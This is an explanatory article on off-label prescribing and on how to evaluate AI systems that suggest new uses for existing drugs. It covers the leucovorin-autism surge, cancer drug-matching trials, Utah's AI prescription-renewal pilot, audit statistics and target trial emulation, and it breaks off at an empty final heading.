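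When deciding whether to pay for an off-label use, many insurers rely on drug compendia, reference works that list each drug's uses and summarise the evidence. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, generally pays for an off-label cancer drug if a recognised compendium supports the use. For other diseases, its prescription plans can cover an off-label use only if one of two named compendia supports it. A listing is therefore worth money to drug companies, and their US trade association once asked Medicare to recognise more compendia, according to Pink Sheet's *PhRMA Proposes New Compendia To Guide Off-Label Rx Coverage*. Off-label listings are common for established drugs. *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines* found them in one compendium for 292 of 486 essential medicines (60%). A use that only a handful of patients with an ultra-rare disease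 have tried is much less likely to be listed.

Companies may not promote their drugs for unapproved uses, but they may share some information about those uses. Under guidance that FDA completed in January 2025, a company can send doctors scientifically sound publications about an unapproved use if it explains their limitations and states that FDA has not approved the use. Doctors need that reminder because, in a national survey, US physicians correctly identified whether FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time.

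China's 2021 Physician Law allows off-label use when no better treatment exists, medical evidence supports it and the patient consents. *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)* reports that in one hospital's obstetrics department, off-label use without sufficient evidence fell from 30% to 9% among inpatients and from 8.3% to 2.5% among outpatients between early 2021 and early 2022. Without a comparison hospital, we can't tell how much of the fall was due to the law.

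### How doctors decide whether it is justified

A careful doctor first considers how serious the disease is and what else the patient could try. The man with Castleman disease was entering hospice care, so he had little to lose from an untested drug. Someone with a mild rash, or with a proven treatment still to try, has much less reason to take that risk.

The doctor then looks at the strength of the evidence. She can accept weaker evidence for a dying patient than for a healthy child, but she still needs some reason to expect a benefit. In the Castleman case, blood samples and laboratory tests pointed to the protein that adalimumab blocks.

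She also asks whether she could undo any harm the drug causes. Many side effects fade when a patient stops taking a tablet, while the effects of a one-time genetic treatment may be permanent. Finally, she decides what to measure and when to stop. The Castleman patient's doctors could follow his platelet count, which made it fairly easy to see whether he was recovering. Without a plan like this, a patient can stay on a useless drug for years because nobody has a clear reason to stop it.

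An AI's ranking can contribute only to the evidence for prescribing a drug outside its approved use. MATRIX, for example, gives a drug the same score for a disease regardless of which other treatments the patient has tried.

### How much off-label use has good evidence behind it

*Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley et al., 2006) provides the best-known estimate of off-label use, based on how US doctors used 160 common drugs in 2001. About 21% of the use was off-label, and 73% of that had little or no scientific support, so about 15% of all use was both off-label and poorly supported. The off-label share varied widely between drugs and reached 83% for gabapentin, an epilepsy medicine.

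Newer estimates of off-label prescribing depend on how it is defined. Blankart and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use*, analysed 1.6 million US prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. They found that 25% were off-label, meaning that the patient had no condition the drug was approved to treat. The figure rose to about 44% when they considered only the condition linked to each prescription. They did not assess how much evidence supported each use.

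Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events*, used records from clinics in Quebec, where doctors noted the reason for each prescription. They followed 46,021 adults who received 151,305 new prescriptions. According to HMP Global Learning Network, 11.8% of the prescriptions were off-label, and 80.9% of those lacked strong evidence.

Patients had 12.5 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months of on-label use, compared with 21.7 for off-label use without strong evidence. That is about 11 more events a year for every 1,000 patients taking a drug. After adjustment for differences such as how many drugs each patient took, the second rate was still 54% higher.

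The rate of adverse drug events was only 10% higher for off-label use with strong evidence than for on-label use, and the difference could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to show that the two risks are the same, as Eguale and colleagues describe them, because it rests on only about 3,400 off-label prescriptions and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 12% lower rate to a 38% higher one. The result does suggest that the danger comes mainly from weak evidence rather than the lack of approval.

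Some of the difference may also come from the patients. An expert quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events* says that people who receive off-label drugs may be more vulnerable to side effects, which may be why companies left them out of trials.

Evidence that looks good can also mislead. Doctors once prescribed hormone replacement therapy off-label to prevent heart disease because observational studies suggested it would. A randomised trial then found that it increased both heart disease and breast cancer, as Kadiyala and colleagues recount.

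### Leucovorin for a rare mutation and for autism

Leucovorin is a form of folate (vitamin B9) that doctors mainly give to cancer patients to reduce the side effects of chemotherapy. It also treats a rare form of cerebral folate deficiency, a shortage of folate in the brain, caused by faults in the FOLR1 gene. This gene encodes the main protein that carries folate into the fluid around the brain. Children with the condition can have seizures, movement disorders and severe developmental delays. It affects about one person in a million, or perhaps 70 children in the US, according to FactCheck.org's article *No Broad Autism Approval for Leucovorin, Despite FDA Commissioner’s Prior Suggestions*.

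Doctors had prescribed leucovorin off-label for these patients for about 20 years. The FDA reviewed the literature and found 23 publications describing 46 people, most of them toddlers. Of the 46, 85% had improved. *The 23 studies the FDA based its expanded leucovorin label on* (López Lloreda, 2025) reports that the drug returned folate in the patients' spinal fluid to normal, reduced seizures and helped them communicate.

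Doctors are more likely to publish successes than failures, so the true response rate is probably below 85%. This was still a good use of limited evidence, because a genetic test identifies the patients, the drug supplies the folate their brains lack, and a laboratory can check whether it has arrived. A large trial was impossible, since pharmaphorum's *FDA approves leucovorin* reports a few dozen known cases worldwide.

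Some researchers think folate shortage also contributes to autism. They suggest some autistic children have antibodies that block the folate receptor, and that leucovorin could make up the shortage. An AI that searches for chains of biological links might well find this one. However, the antibodies are also common in non-autistic relatives, as Perrone (2026) reports in *FDA finds little evidence that the generic drug leucovorin can help people*. A child can also have the antibodies without having low folate in the spinal fluid.

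In February 2025, a national television programme featured a family who said leucovorin had greatly improved their child's language. Prescriptions for autistic children soon rose from about 34 per 100,000 outpatient visits in earlier years to 335 by August 2025, according to UC San Diego's *Leucovorin Prescriptions for Children with Autism Surged After Public Attention* (2026).

At a White House press conference on autism on 22 September, FDA commissioner Marty Makary announced a change to leucovorin's label and said, "Hundreds of thousands of kids, in my opinion, will benefit." But the formal notice described evidence for the rare genetic condition, and George Tidmarsh, then head of FDA's drug centre, soon said the agency was not proposing to approve the drug for autism.

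By then, many families had heard the broader claim. Prescriptions for children aged 5 to 17 were about 71% above the expected level after the briefing, and 93% above it in the first month, according to Brown University's *White House autism briefing linked to swift shifts in prescribing patterns* (2026). Autistic children made up 4% of the children in the data but received 72% of the prescriptions. By November, the rate among autistic children had reached 835 per 100,000 visits, about 25 times its old level. The 71% increase is much smaller because it is measured against a forecast from earlier trends, and prescriptions were already rising before the briefing.

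University of Michigan's *More leucovorin prescribed to kids after federal officials touted its unproven benefits* reports data from nearly all US retail pharmacies. These pharmacies dispensed leucovorin to 47,394 children in 2025, and the weekly number rose from 734 at the start of the year to 5,858 at the end. Some of these children were cancer patients. The number was also already rising before the federal officials' press conference in September, so it is hard to say how much of the later increase was due to the press conference, although prescriptions for adults showed no similar jump.

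The evidence for using leucovorin to treat autism then became weaker. The largest trial had reported that 24 weeks of the drug reduced symptom severity in 77 autistic children, compared with placebo. Thomas Challman and Scott Myers, two paediatricians at Geisinger College of Health Sciences, noticed inconsistent numbers in the trial, and the journal retracted it in January 2026. According to the retraction notice, Panda, Sharawat and colleagues (2026), *Retraction Note*, a statistical review could not reproduce the results from the researchers' own data. Panda told López Lloreda (2026), in *Largest leucovorin-autism trial retracted*, that the errors were unintentional and the team would submit a corrected version. Only four other randomised trials have tested the drug in autistic people, and critics say they were small and poorly blinded.

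On 10 March 2026, FDA approved leucovorin for cerebral folate deficiency in patients with a confirmed FOLR1 variant. The agency based the decision on published case reports and on evidence of how the drug works. Officials told reporters that they had narrowed their review to the use with the strongest evidence.

The retraction does not show that leucovorin fails in autism, and some children may benefit. But doctors have much less excuse for relying on thin evidence in autism, because a large trial is possible. A trial could distinguish a 50% response rate from a 30% one with 186 patients, about one in every 250 of the children who received leucovorin in 2025.

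Some researchers suspect that the surge in demand from autism patients contributed to shortages for people with cancer. Families reported trouble filling prescriptions, and the FDA allowed imports to increase the supply. David Mandell, an autism researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American that many families had paid for the drug themselves with money they could have spent on something better (*FDA declines to approve drug touted by Trump*).

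FDA's limits on promotion did not prevent any of this because they restrict drug companies, and the publicity came from a television programme and government officials. For the same reason, they would not normally stop a chatbot from recommending leucovorin for autism, although FDA's rules on medical devices might.

### Who is responsible for an AI's suggestion

An AI has no licence to prescribe, so responsibility falls first on the doctor who signs the prescription. An injured patient might also sue the hospital or the AI's developer, but the law on developers' liability is unsettled. In 2019, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that doctors are safest using AI to confirm decisions that already fit standard care. A doctor who departs from standard care on an AI's advice is in a weak legal position if the patient is harmed.

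Jurors may be less hostile to such a doctor than this suggests. In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this with 2,000 US adults acting as mock jurors. Each read about a doctor whose decision to accept or reject an AI's advice harmed the patient. When the AI recommended standard care, doctors who followed it were blamed less than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected a recommendation for non-standard care and gave the standard treatment gained no similar protection.

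Real jurors also hear expert witnesses and instructions from a judge, so they may decide differently. For many ultra-rare diseases, the doctor has no standard treatment to use instead. In those cases, her best defence is a record, written before treatment began, of why the disease justified the risk, what evidence she checked and how she planned to monitor the patient. A printout of the AI's score would not show that she had considered any of this.

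Patients need much of the same information. US courts have generally not required doctors to tell patients that a use is off-label, as long as they explain the risks and alternatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* lists requiring disclosure as one option for Congress. *Off-label use of medicines in South Africa* argues that informed consent already obliges doctors to tell patients, and lists failure to obtain it as one ground on which patients have sued.

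The stricter view makes more sense when the suggestion comes from an AI and nobody has tested it. People tend to assume that a prescribed drug has been shown to work for their illness. The doctor should correct that assumption and explain how many similar patients have taken the drug and what happened to them. If the AI's ranking was an important reason for choosing the drug, she should say so and explain what is known about the AI's accuracy. The patient also needs to know what the drug will cost and what result would lead the doctor to stop it.

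Compendia could in principle list uses that an AI proposed. The source of an idea doesn't matter once researchers have published good results from patients, and the leucovorin approval shows that 46 cases can be enough when the mechanism is clear. But an AI's score alone should not justify a listing. Insurers might start to pay for the drug, and doctors might assume that someone had tested it. If developers also copied the listing into their training data as a known treatment, the next model would probably rank the drug highly, and its agreement with the first model would look like independent support.

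### Why so many prescriptions teach so little

Off-label prescribing could in theory test an AI's suggestions at little extra cost, because doctors are treating the patients anyway. The main objection is that usually nobody records the results in a form others can use. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* notes that a single doctor may see too few patients to distinguish a real effect from a placebo effect or natural recovery.

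Widespread use does not by itself show whether a drug works. US pharmacies dispensed about 150,000 leucovorin prescriptions to children in 2025, but the published analyses of the surge counted prescriptions without measuring whether the children improved. The records UC San Diego researchers used did not always show why a doctor had prescribed the drug.

The antidepressant trazodone, which many doctors prescribe for insomnia, shows how long doubts about an off-label use can last. The FDA approved it for depression in 1981, and experts still disagree about whether it helps people sleep. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against it, while two systematic reviews concluded that it works. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that Americans spent $195 million on trazodone for insomnia in 2019, about ten times the typical $19 million cost of a trial for FDA approval. Its makers have little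 reason to pay for a trial because the drug is generic. A company that paid for one would share any gain from a good result with its competitors, and a bad result could cost it much of its revenue. Most drugs that an AI proposes for new uses probably have the same problem, since many are old and cheap.

One reply to this objection is to collect the results in a registry. FDA and the US National Institutes of Health run CURE ID, where doctors report what happened when they used an approved drug in a new way. According to FDA Law Blog's *Old Drugs, New Tricks*, doctors fill in a standard form for each case, and researchers use the combined reports to find drugs worth testing. In May 2026, FDA invited public comment on its wider efforts to find new uses for approved drugs (*Drug Repurposing for Unmet Medical Needs; Request for Information*).

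Voluntary reports can be badly misleading, however. Suppose that 100 patients take a useless drug and 30 improve anyway. If doctors report 80% of the improvements and 20% of the failures, the registry will contain 24 successes and 14 failures, an apparent success rate of 63%.

To avoid this, doctors need to register patients before they know the outcome. The Spanish study came close by identifying patients from their doctors' requests and following them for six months after treatment began. Dutch researchers go further in DRUP, a trial that gives patients approved cancer drugs off-label under a common protocol. A hospital could do the same on a small scale by registering every patient who receives an AI-suggested drug on the day of the first prescription, along with the AI's score and the outcome the doctor hopes to change. The registry would then include patients who got worse or stopped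 coming, although it would still lack an untreated comparison group.

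## Testing the AI system across many different patients

A registry of AI-suggested prescriptions could test the AI as well as the drugs. There may never be enough patients for a confirmatory trial of aprepitant in CLIFAHDD, but a single Recommender makes thousands of suggestions for different drugs and diseases, and researchers can measure how often following them helps. A trial of the system's choices can therefore enroll a hundred patients with a hundred different diseases.

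Cancer researchers have run trials like this for over a decade, using written rules instead of an AI to assign treatments. Too few patients share a given tumour type and mutation to test each drug separately, so these trials are "essentially testing the treatment allocation algorithm itself", as du Rusquec, Dupain and colleagues (2026) write in *SHIVA02 Trial*.

### Randomised trials of matching rules

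SHIVA, a French trial, tested rules that matched 11 approved drugs, all used off-label, to abnormalities in patients' tumours, regardless of the organ where the cancer had started. Of 741 patients screened, 293 had a match, and researchers randomly assigned 195 of them to the matched drug or to a treatment their doctor chose. *Molecularly targeted therapy based on tumour molecular profiling versus conventional therapy* (2015) reports a median of 2.3 months before the cancer progressed on matched drugs and 2.0 months on the doctors' choices. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two groups got worse or died, was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.19), where 1 means no difference. The trial therefore found no clear benefit but could not rule out a moderate one.

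ROME, an Italian trial, had a better result. *Genomically matched therapy in advanced solid tumors* (Marchetti, Curigliano and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers screened 1,794 patients, and a board of specialists discussed the 897 who had a possible match. The researchers randomly assigned 400 of them to matched or usual treatment. Tumours shrank substantially in 17.5% of patients on matched treatment and 10% on usual treatment. After a year, 22% of the matched group and 8% of the usual-treatment group were alive without progression. Median survival was 9.1 months with matched treatment and 7.9 months with usual treatment, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the usual-treatment group later switched to a matched drug, which may have hidden a survival benefit.

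The two trials differed in several ways that could explain the results. SHIVA's rules assigned drugs automatically, while ROME's specialists weighed the evidence for each patient and rejected many matches. ROME's patients had received only one or two earlier treatments, while SHIVA's had received many. ROME's board recommended immunotherapy for 45% of its patients, but SHIVA did not offer it. According to *Clinical trial design in the era of precision medicine*, many of SHIVA's matches had little biological basis, and about 80% of patients received either hormone drugs or one other class of drug. Marchetti and colleagues also credit ROME's use of fresh samples from metastases, but SHIVA required those too.

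Unlike ROME, most randomised trials of this kind have found no benefit. Du Rusquec and colleagues suggest that fixed rules quickly go out of date as new drugs appear. ROME is therefore evidence for one combination of genetic test, drug list and specialist board, so an AI that matches drugs to patients would need its own trial.

### What an average result can hide

ROME's average result is weak evidence about any one match. In the matched group, 77 patients had tumours with many mutations or with a DNA-repair fault called microsatellite instability, either of which can make immunotherapy more likely to work. Of these, 22 responded, compared with 10 of 76 similar patients on usual treatment. Among the other patients, 13 of 123 responded to matched treatment and 10 of 124 to usual treatment. So 12 of the 15 extra responses came from a type of match that doctors already had good reason to think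 would work.

This comparison was not part of the trial's plan, and response is only one measure of benefit. Another is time without progression, which for patients with changes in the HER2 gene was a median of 4.6 months on matched drugs and 2.6 months on usual treatment. But the average did not apply to everyone. In breast cancer, 4 of 20 patients responded to matched treatment and 7 of 20 to usual treatment, though this difference could be due to chance.

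An AI could have good average results because it does well on well-studied diseases, yet still be useless for a child with CLIFAHDD. Researchers should report its results separately for diseases with plenty of data and diseases with almost none. The second group will often have too few patients to be sure how well the AI works for them, but a combined figure would hide that uncertainty.

Another approach compares how long each patient goes without progression on standard treatment and then on a matched drug. SHIVA02 enrolled 263 patients, gave them standard treatment, and offered a matched drug if their cancer progressed. Only 34 received one, and those who didn't were often too ill by then. Eleven of the 34 (32%) went at least 30% longer without progression on the matched drug than on standard treatment.

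The median time was about two months on both treatments, so that result doesn't show that a third of them benefited. Such comparisons mislead because times to progression vary so much that many patients do better on their next treatment whether or not it is matched to their tumour. In the original SHIVA trial, patients could switch in either direction. *Treatment According to Molecular Profiling in Relapsed/Refractory Cancer Patients* reports that 37% of those who moved to a matched drug passed the same 30% mark, as did 61% of those who moved from a matched drug to standard treatment.

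### Small groups that can stop early

DRUP, the Dutch trial of off-label cancer drugs, gives each match its own small cohort, such as patients with the same type of tumour and the same mutation who all take the same drug. Haj Mohammad, Timmer and colleagues (2024) explain in *The evolution of precision oncology* that doctors first treat eight patients. If none benefits, the cohort closes. If at least one does, 16 more can join, and the match is a success if at least five of the 24 benefit. Benefit means that the tumour shrinks or stays stable for at least 16 weeks.

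A cohort fails the first stage only if all eight patients fail to benefit. If the true benefit rate is r, then:

chance of passing the first stage = 1 − (1 − r)⁸

A drug that benefits 10% of patients passes the first stage 57% of the time, and one that benefits 30% passes 94% of the time, so this stage discards few good drugs but lets through more than half of the poor ones. The 10% drug passes both stages about 8% of the time, and the 30% drug about 85% of the time. If one match in ten is good, about 55% of the cohorts that pass both stages are good matches, so DRUP treats success as a reason for further study.

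One such cohort tested nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, in tumours with microsatellite instability. It benefited 63% of patients, and 62% in a larger follow-up cohort. Since July 2022, Dutch patients with these tumours have had access to it through their insurance if earlier treatment has failed. By contrast, palbociclib and ribociclib, two drugs that block cell division, benefited only 15% of 139 patients across DRUP and a similar Australian trial, and no patient's tumour shrank enough to count as a response. The researchers stopped enrolling patients for those drugs and published the result.

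Across the whole trial, 33% of patients benefited. But DRUP has no comparison group, and some slow-growing tumours would have stayed stable for 16 weeks anyway.

Even in a country with 35 participating hospitals, most matches occurred in too few patients to complete the test. By November 2023, DRUP had 218 open cohorts, and the median cohort had two patients. Only 44 cohorts had ever reached the second stage. Researchers in other European countries now run similar trials and share their data. *Off-target drug repurposing for rare and ultra-rare cancers* (2026) proposes using trials like DRUP for matches with weaker evidence, but only in patients with no standard treatment left.

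A trial can help evaluate a Recommender even if each suggestion is tested in only two patients. Testing 100 suggestions this way would require 200 patients and could estimate an average benefit rate of 30% to within about six to nine percentage points, depending on how similar the results were between patients given the same suggestion. The trial could not identify which suggestions were good.

### The first trials of AI suggestions

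The six trials that Cures Within Reach is funding are a small start. The rare-disease trials include clonazepam for DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome, aprepitant for CLIFAHDD, and a diabetes drug for patients with reduced consciousness. If three of the six drugs worked, the 95% confidence interval for the AI's success rate would run from 12% to 88%. That calculation assumes that the same system made all six suggestions. Translator, a knowledge-graph system from the US National Institutes of Health, suggested clonazepam for DeSanto-Shinawi syndrome. If other systems made the rest, we would learn even less about any one system from the six results.

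A larger set of results may come from MATRIX, a project funded by the US health research agency ARPA-H. ARPA-H's *MATRIX* says the agency will take at least 30 of the project's top candidates into laboratory and clinical testing. If six of 30 worked in patients, the confidence interval for the success rate would be 8% to 39%, which is narrow enough to be useful to a doctor. People will help choose the 30, so the result would describe the AI and its reviewers together. In Singapore, researchers are already giving patients with advanced cancer the drugs that an AI recommends based on their tumour's mutations, according to *A multi-task domain-adapted model to predict chemotherapy response from mutations*.

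### Agreement with experts

Trials in patients are slow, so developers often measure how well an AI agrees with experts instead. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful examples. It describes a six-month test at a Chicago hospital of TrialGPT 2.0, an AI system from the National Institutes of Health that recommends clinical trials for patients to join. A board of cancer specialists reviewed 27 patients. The AI and the hospital's staff searched for trials separately, and the board then chose from the two lists.

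The board made 54 final recommendations. The AI alone had found 37 of these, the staff alone nine, and both had found eight. In ten cases, the AI found a suitable trial when the staff had found none. The board recommended only 45 of the AI's 339 suggestions and judged 282 others eligible but not worth pursuing.

In three cases, the AI missed every trial the board chose. It ruled one patient out of a trial for people with untreated lung cancer because the record mentioned chemotherapy. The specialists realised that earlier doctors had mistaken the lung tumour for the spread of another cancer, so the lung cancer itself had never really been treated.

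The staff and the AI searched separately, so the AI could not influence the staff's list. The study shows that the AI finds options that people miss. Fang and colleagues did not measure whether the patients joined the trials or lived longer, so the board's opinion was the only standard of success.

IBM's Watson for Oncology shows how much that standard can mislead. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped train Watson to recommend cancer treatments, and hospitals in several countries adopted it in the 2010s. In 2018, S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues at Manipal hospitals in India reported that Watson agreed with their specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. They counted it as agreeing if it either recommended the specialists' choice or listed that choice for consideration. In a South Korean study of colon cancer, Watson agreed with the doctors only about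 half the time.

Neither figure measured whether patients did better with Watson's advice. Later in 2018, the news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. According to STAT, the doctors had trained Watson on a small number of hypothetical patients and on their own treatment preferences. An AI that learns one group of experts' preferences can agree with similar experts very often, including when they are wrong.

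Agreement with specialists is an even worse measure for an untreated disease. No specialist had tried adalimumab for Castleman disease, so the test would have counted that suggestion as a mistake. An AI that suggested only what specialists already prescribe would score well but wouldn't help these patients.

### How to audit a Recommender

A hospital can begin by running the AI silently. The AI receives real patients' records, and the hospital stores its dated recommendations without showing them to the treating doctors. Reviewers can then look for dangerous suggestions, such as a drug the patient is allergic to, without exposing any patient to them.

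Silent running cannot show whether a patient would have benefited from a drug she never took. Researchers could test this by copying the design of the ROME trial. The AI would suggest a treatment for every patient, and the researchers would then randomly assign each patient to either the suggested treatment or usual care.

If the AI gives probabilities, the hospital can also check its calibration: about 80% of the drugs to which it gives an 80% chance should work. A common measure of how good the probabilities are is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

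Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose that 60% of an AI's suggestions work. If the AI gives every suggestion a 90% chance of working, its score is 0.33. If it gives every suggestion a 60% chance, its score is 0.24. The 60% predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help in choosing between drugs because they are all the same. The hospital therefore also needs to know whether drugs that the AI gives a higher chance of working do work more often.

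Calibration can fail in rare diseases without affecting the overall figures much. Suppose an AI gives each of 1,000 suggestions a 75% chance of working. Of these, 900 are for common diseases, and 80% of them work. The other 100 are for rare diseases, and only 30% of them work. The overall success rate is 75%, so the AI would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who did not separate the two groups.

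Once doctors start to use the advice, the hospital needs a rule for when to stop. One option is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. If a hospital would accept serious errors in 0.5% of recommendations but not in 2%, it tracks how likely the results so far are under the 2% rate relative to the 0.5% rate. This ratio starts at 1. Each serious error multiplies it by 4 (2% divided by 0.5%), and each recommendation without one multiplies it by about 0.985 (98% divided by 99.5%).

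The hospital stops using the AI if the ratio reaches 19 and passes it if the ratio falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of stopping an acceptable AI, or passing an unacceptable one, to about 5%. An AI with no serious errors passes after 194 cases, and one error raises the number to 287. Three errors within the first 82 cases end the trial. Fixing the rule in advance prevents people who check the results repeatedly from stopping when they like the answer.

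### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a staged test of an AI that renews prescriptions. The system, from the company Doctronic, covers about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions. It cannot start a patient on a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. State and federal law do not allow an AI to renew prescriptions, but Utah waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it will not intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

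The evidence before launch came from a different task, urgent care. Doctronic had compared its AI with clinicians in 500 cases, according to Deseret News (2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the AI's diagnosis matched the clinicians' in four out of five cases and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99%. But whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug often depends on how their kidneys and blood pressure have changed over months, which a single urgent-care visit does not test.

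The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes the pilot's three phases. In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In phase two, a physician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them. In phase three, physicians check a random sample. The letter requires "consistent safety" before each move to the next phase but gives no numerical threshold.

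Published accounts of the review thresholds differ. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says that physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 retrospectively. According to Medical Economics (2026), they review the first 250 decisions in each drug class. The difference matters because 250 renewals spread over 190 drugs would average only one or two per drug.

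An AI system that makes no serious errors in 250 cases could still plausibly have a true error rate as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. Another 1,000 cases without a serious error would lower the limit to 0.24%.

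The rule of three also holds only if the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit for 250 cases doubles to 2.4%. Small samples in the later phases could also miss rare errors. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. If 10,000 renewals included ten serious errors, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time. Physicians could check more renewals of the riskiest drugs, but they would still need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

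The results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The figure rose to 97% when a renewal was counted as appropriate if either physician approved it. The second review could only increase agreement, because it excluded renewals the first physician had approved. The AI referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who judged 31% of these referrals too cautious.

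The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If the AI missed a recent kidney test, the reviewer could miss it too. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that pharmacy records, on which the AI relies, often lack laboratory results, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug. The memo recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full records. It also proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and asking patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each renewal.

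About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, an outside team that tried to make the system fail found vulnerabilities. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but officials refused because physicians were still approving every renewal.

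Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The state has since begun an independent review. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report monthly how often physicians agree with the AI and any harm the company learns of.

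AI recommendations are far easier to check for prescription renewals than for rare-disease treatments. Renewals are common, and a physician with the full record can usually tell whether one is sensible. Auditors of a system like MATRIX would have fewer cases and would have to wait much longer to learn which suggestions were wrong.

### When the model changes

An AI system's track record applies only to the version that produced it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians found some referrals too cautious. Those referrals were about 9% of all cases. If the AI began approving them, it would be making decisions it had previously left to physicians, and the 91% agreement rate would not cover those decisions.

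Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, warns of this kind of "scope creep". She fears that vendors could make large changes to a tool after its adoption with less scrutiny than it first received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Utah's programme has also grown to include AI systems from Legion, Nolla and August AI by October, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*. Doctronic's results are not evidence that these other systems are safe.

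Some of the earlier evidence can still apply after an update. A hospital can run the old and new versions on the same patients and look first at the recommendations that changed. Suppose the old version's serious error rate was at most 1.2% and the new version gives the same advice in 95% of cases. Even if every changed recommendation were a serious error, the new rate would be at most about 6.2%, and reviewers could quickly lower that limit by checking the changed cases. The hospital should use recent patients for this comparison, because the developer may have trained the new version on earlier ones.

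The FDA lets companies plan some updates to AI medical devices in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, a few months after DiAngelo (2024) reported on a draft that covered all medical devices.

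This suits a company that wants to retrain a model on more scans of the same kind. It is harder to apply to a Recommender built on a general-purpose language model, because a new version can change its answers in ways the plan does not cover. Software that is exempt from device regulation because doctors can review its reasoning does not need a plan. A hospital using such software could still write similar terms into its contract, including notice of every update and the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

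## Evidence from patient records and untreated comparison groups

A hospital that registers every patient who takes an AI-suggested drug still needs a comparison group of patients who did not take it. Researchers can often build one without running a trial by using data from insurers, hospitals and disease registries. But doctors and patients chose the treatments, and their reasons may also have affected the outcome.

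### Designing the study as if it were a trial

Suppose an AI suggests that a common blood-pressure drug could slow a rare kidney disease. Some patients with the disease already take the drug for their blood pressure. Researchers are less likely to go wrong if they imitate a trial than if they simply compare these patients with patients who don't take the drug. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out this approach, called target trial emulation, in 2016.

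The researchers begin by writing the protocol of the trial they would have run. The trial might admit adults who have had the disease for less than two years and have never taken the drug, and compare how many have kidney failure or die within three years. The researchers then look in the records for patients, treatments and outcomes that match the protocol.

Next, analysts set the start of follow-up. In a trial, patients qualify, receive their treatment assignment and enter follow-up at the same moment. In records, these can happen at different times, which can cause an error called immortal time bias. Suppose 200 patients are diagnosed and the drug does nothing. In the first year 40 die, and then 80 of the 160 survivors start the drug. In the second year 16 of those 80 die, and so do 16 of the 80 who never start it. An analyst who counts from diagnosis would find that 16 of 80 treated patients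 died (20%), compared with 56 of 120 untreated patients (47%). The drug would seem to prevent more than half of the deaths, because patients had to survive the first year to count as treated. If follow-up starts at one year for both groups, the death rate is 20% in each.

Researchers studying a blood-pressure drug prefer to compare its new users with new users of a different blood-pressure drug, rather than with patients who take none. Untreated patients may have milder disease or rarely see a doctor, so the two groups of new users are usually more similar.

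Even then, doctors may give one of the drugs to patients whose kidneys are already failing. That is confounding by indication, in which the reason for prescribing a drug also affects the outcome, and it could make a good drug look harmful. Researchers adjust for it with a propensity score, which is the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives the drug:

e(x) = P(drug | x)

Researchers estimate each patient's probability of receiving the treatment, called a propensity score, from age, kidney function and whatever else the records contain. They then pair each treated patient with an untreated one who has nearly the same score. The two may differ in age or kidney function, but across many pairs those differences tend to cancel out. The method cannot balance factors missing from the records.

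### How often record studies agree with trials

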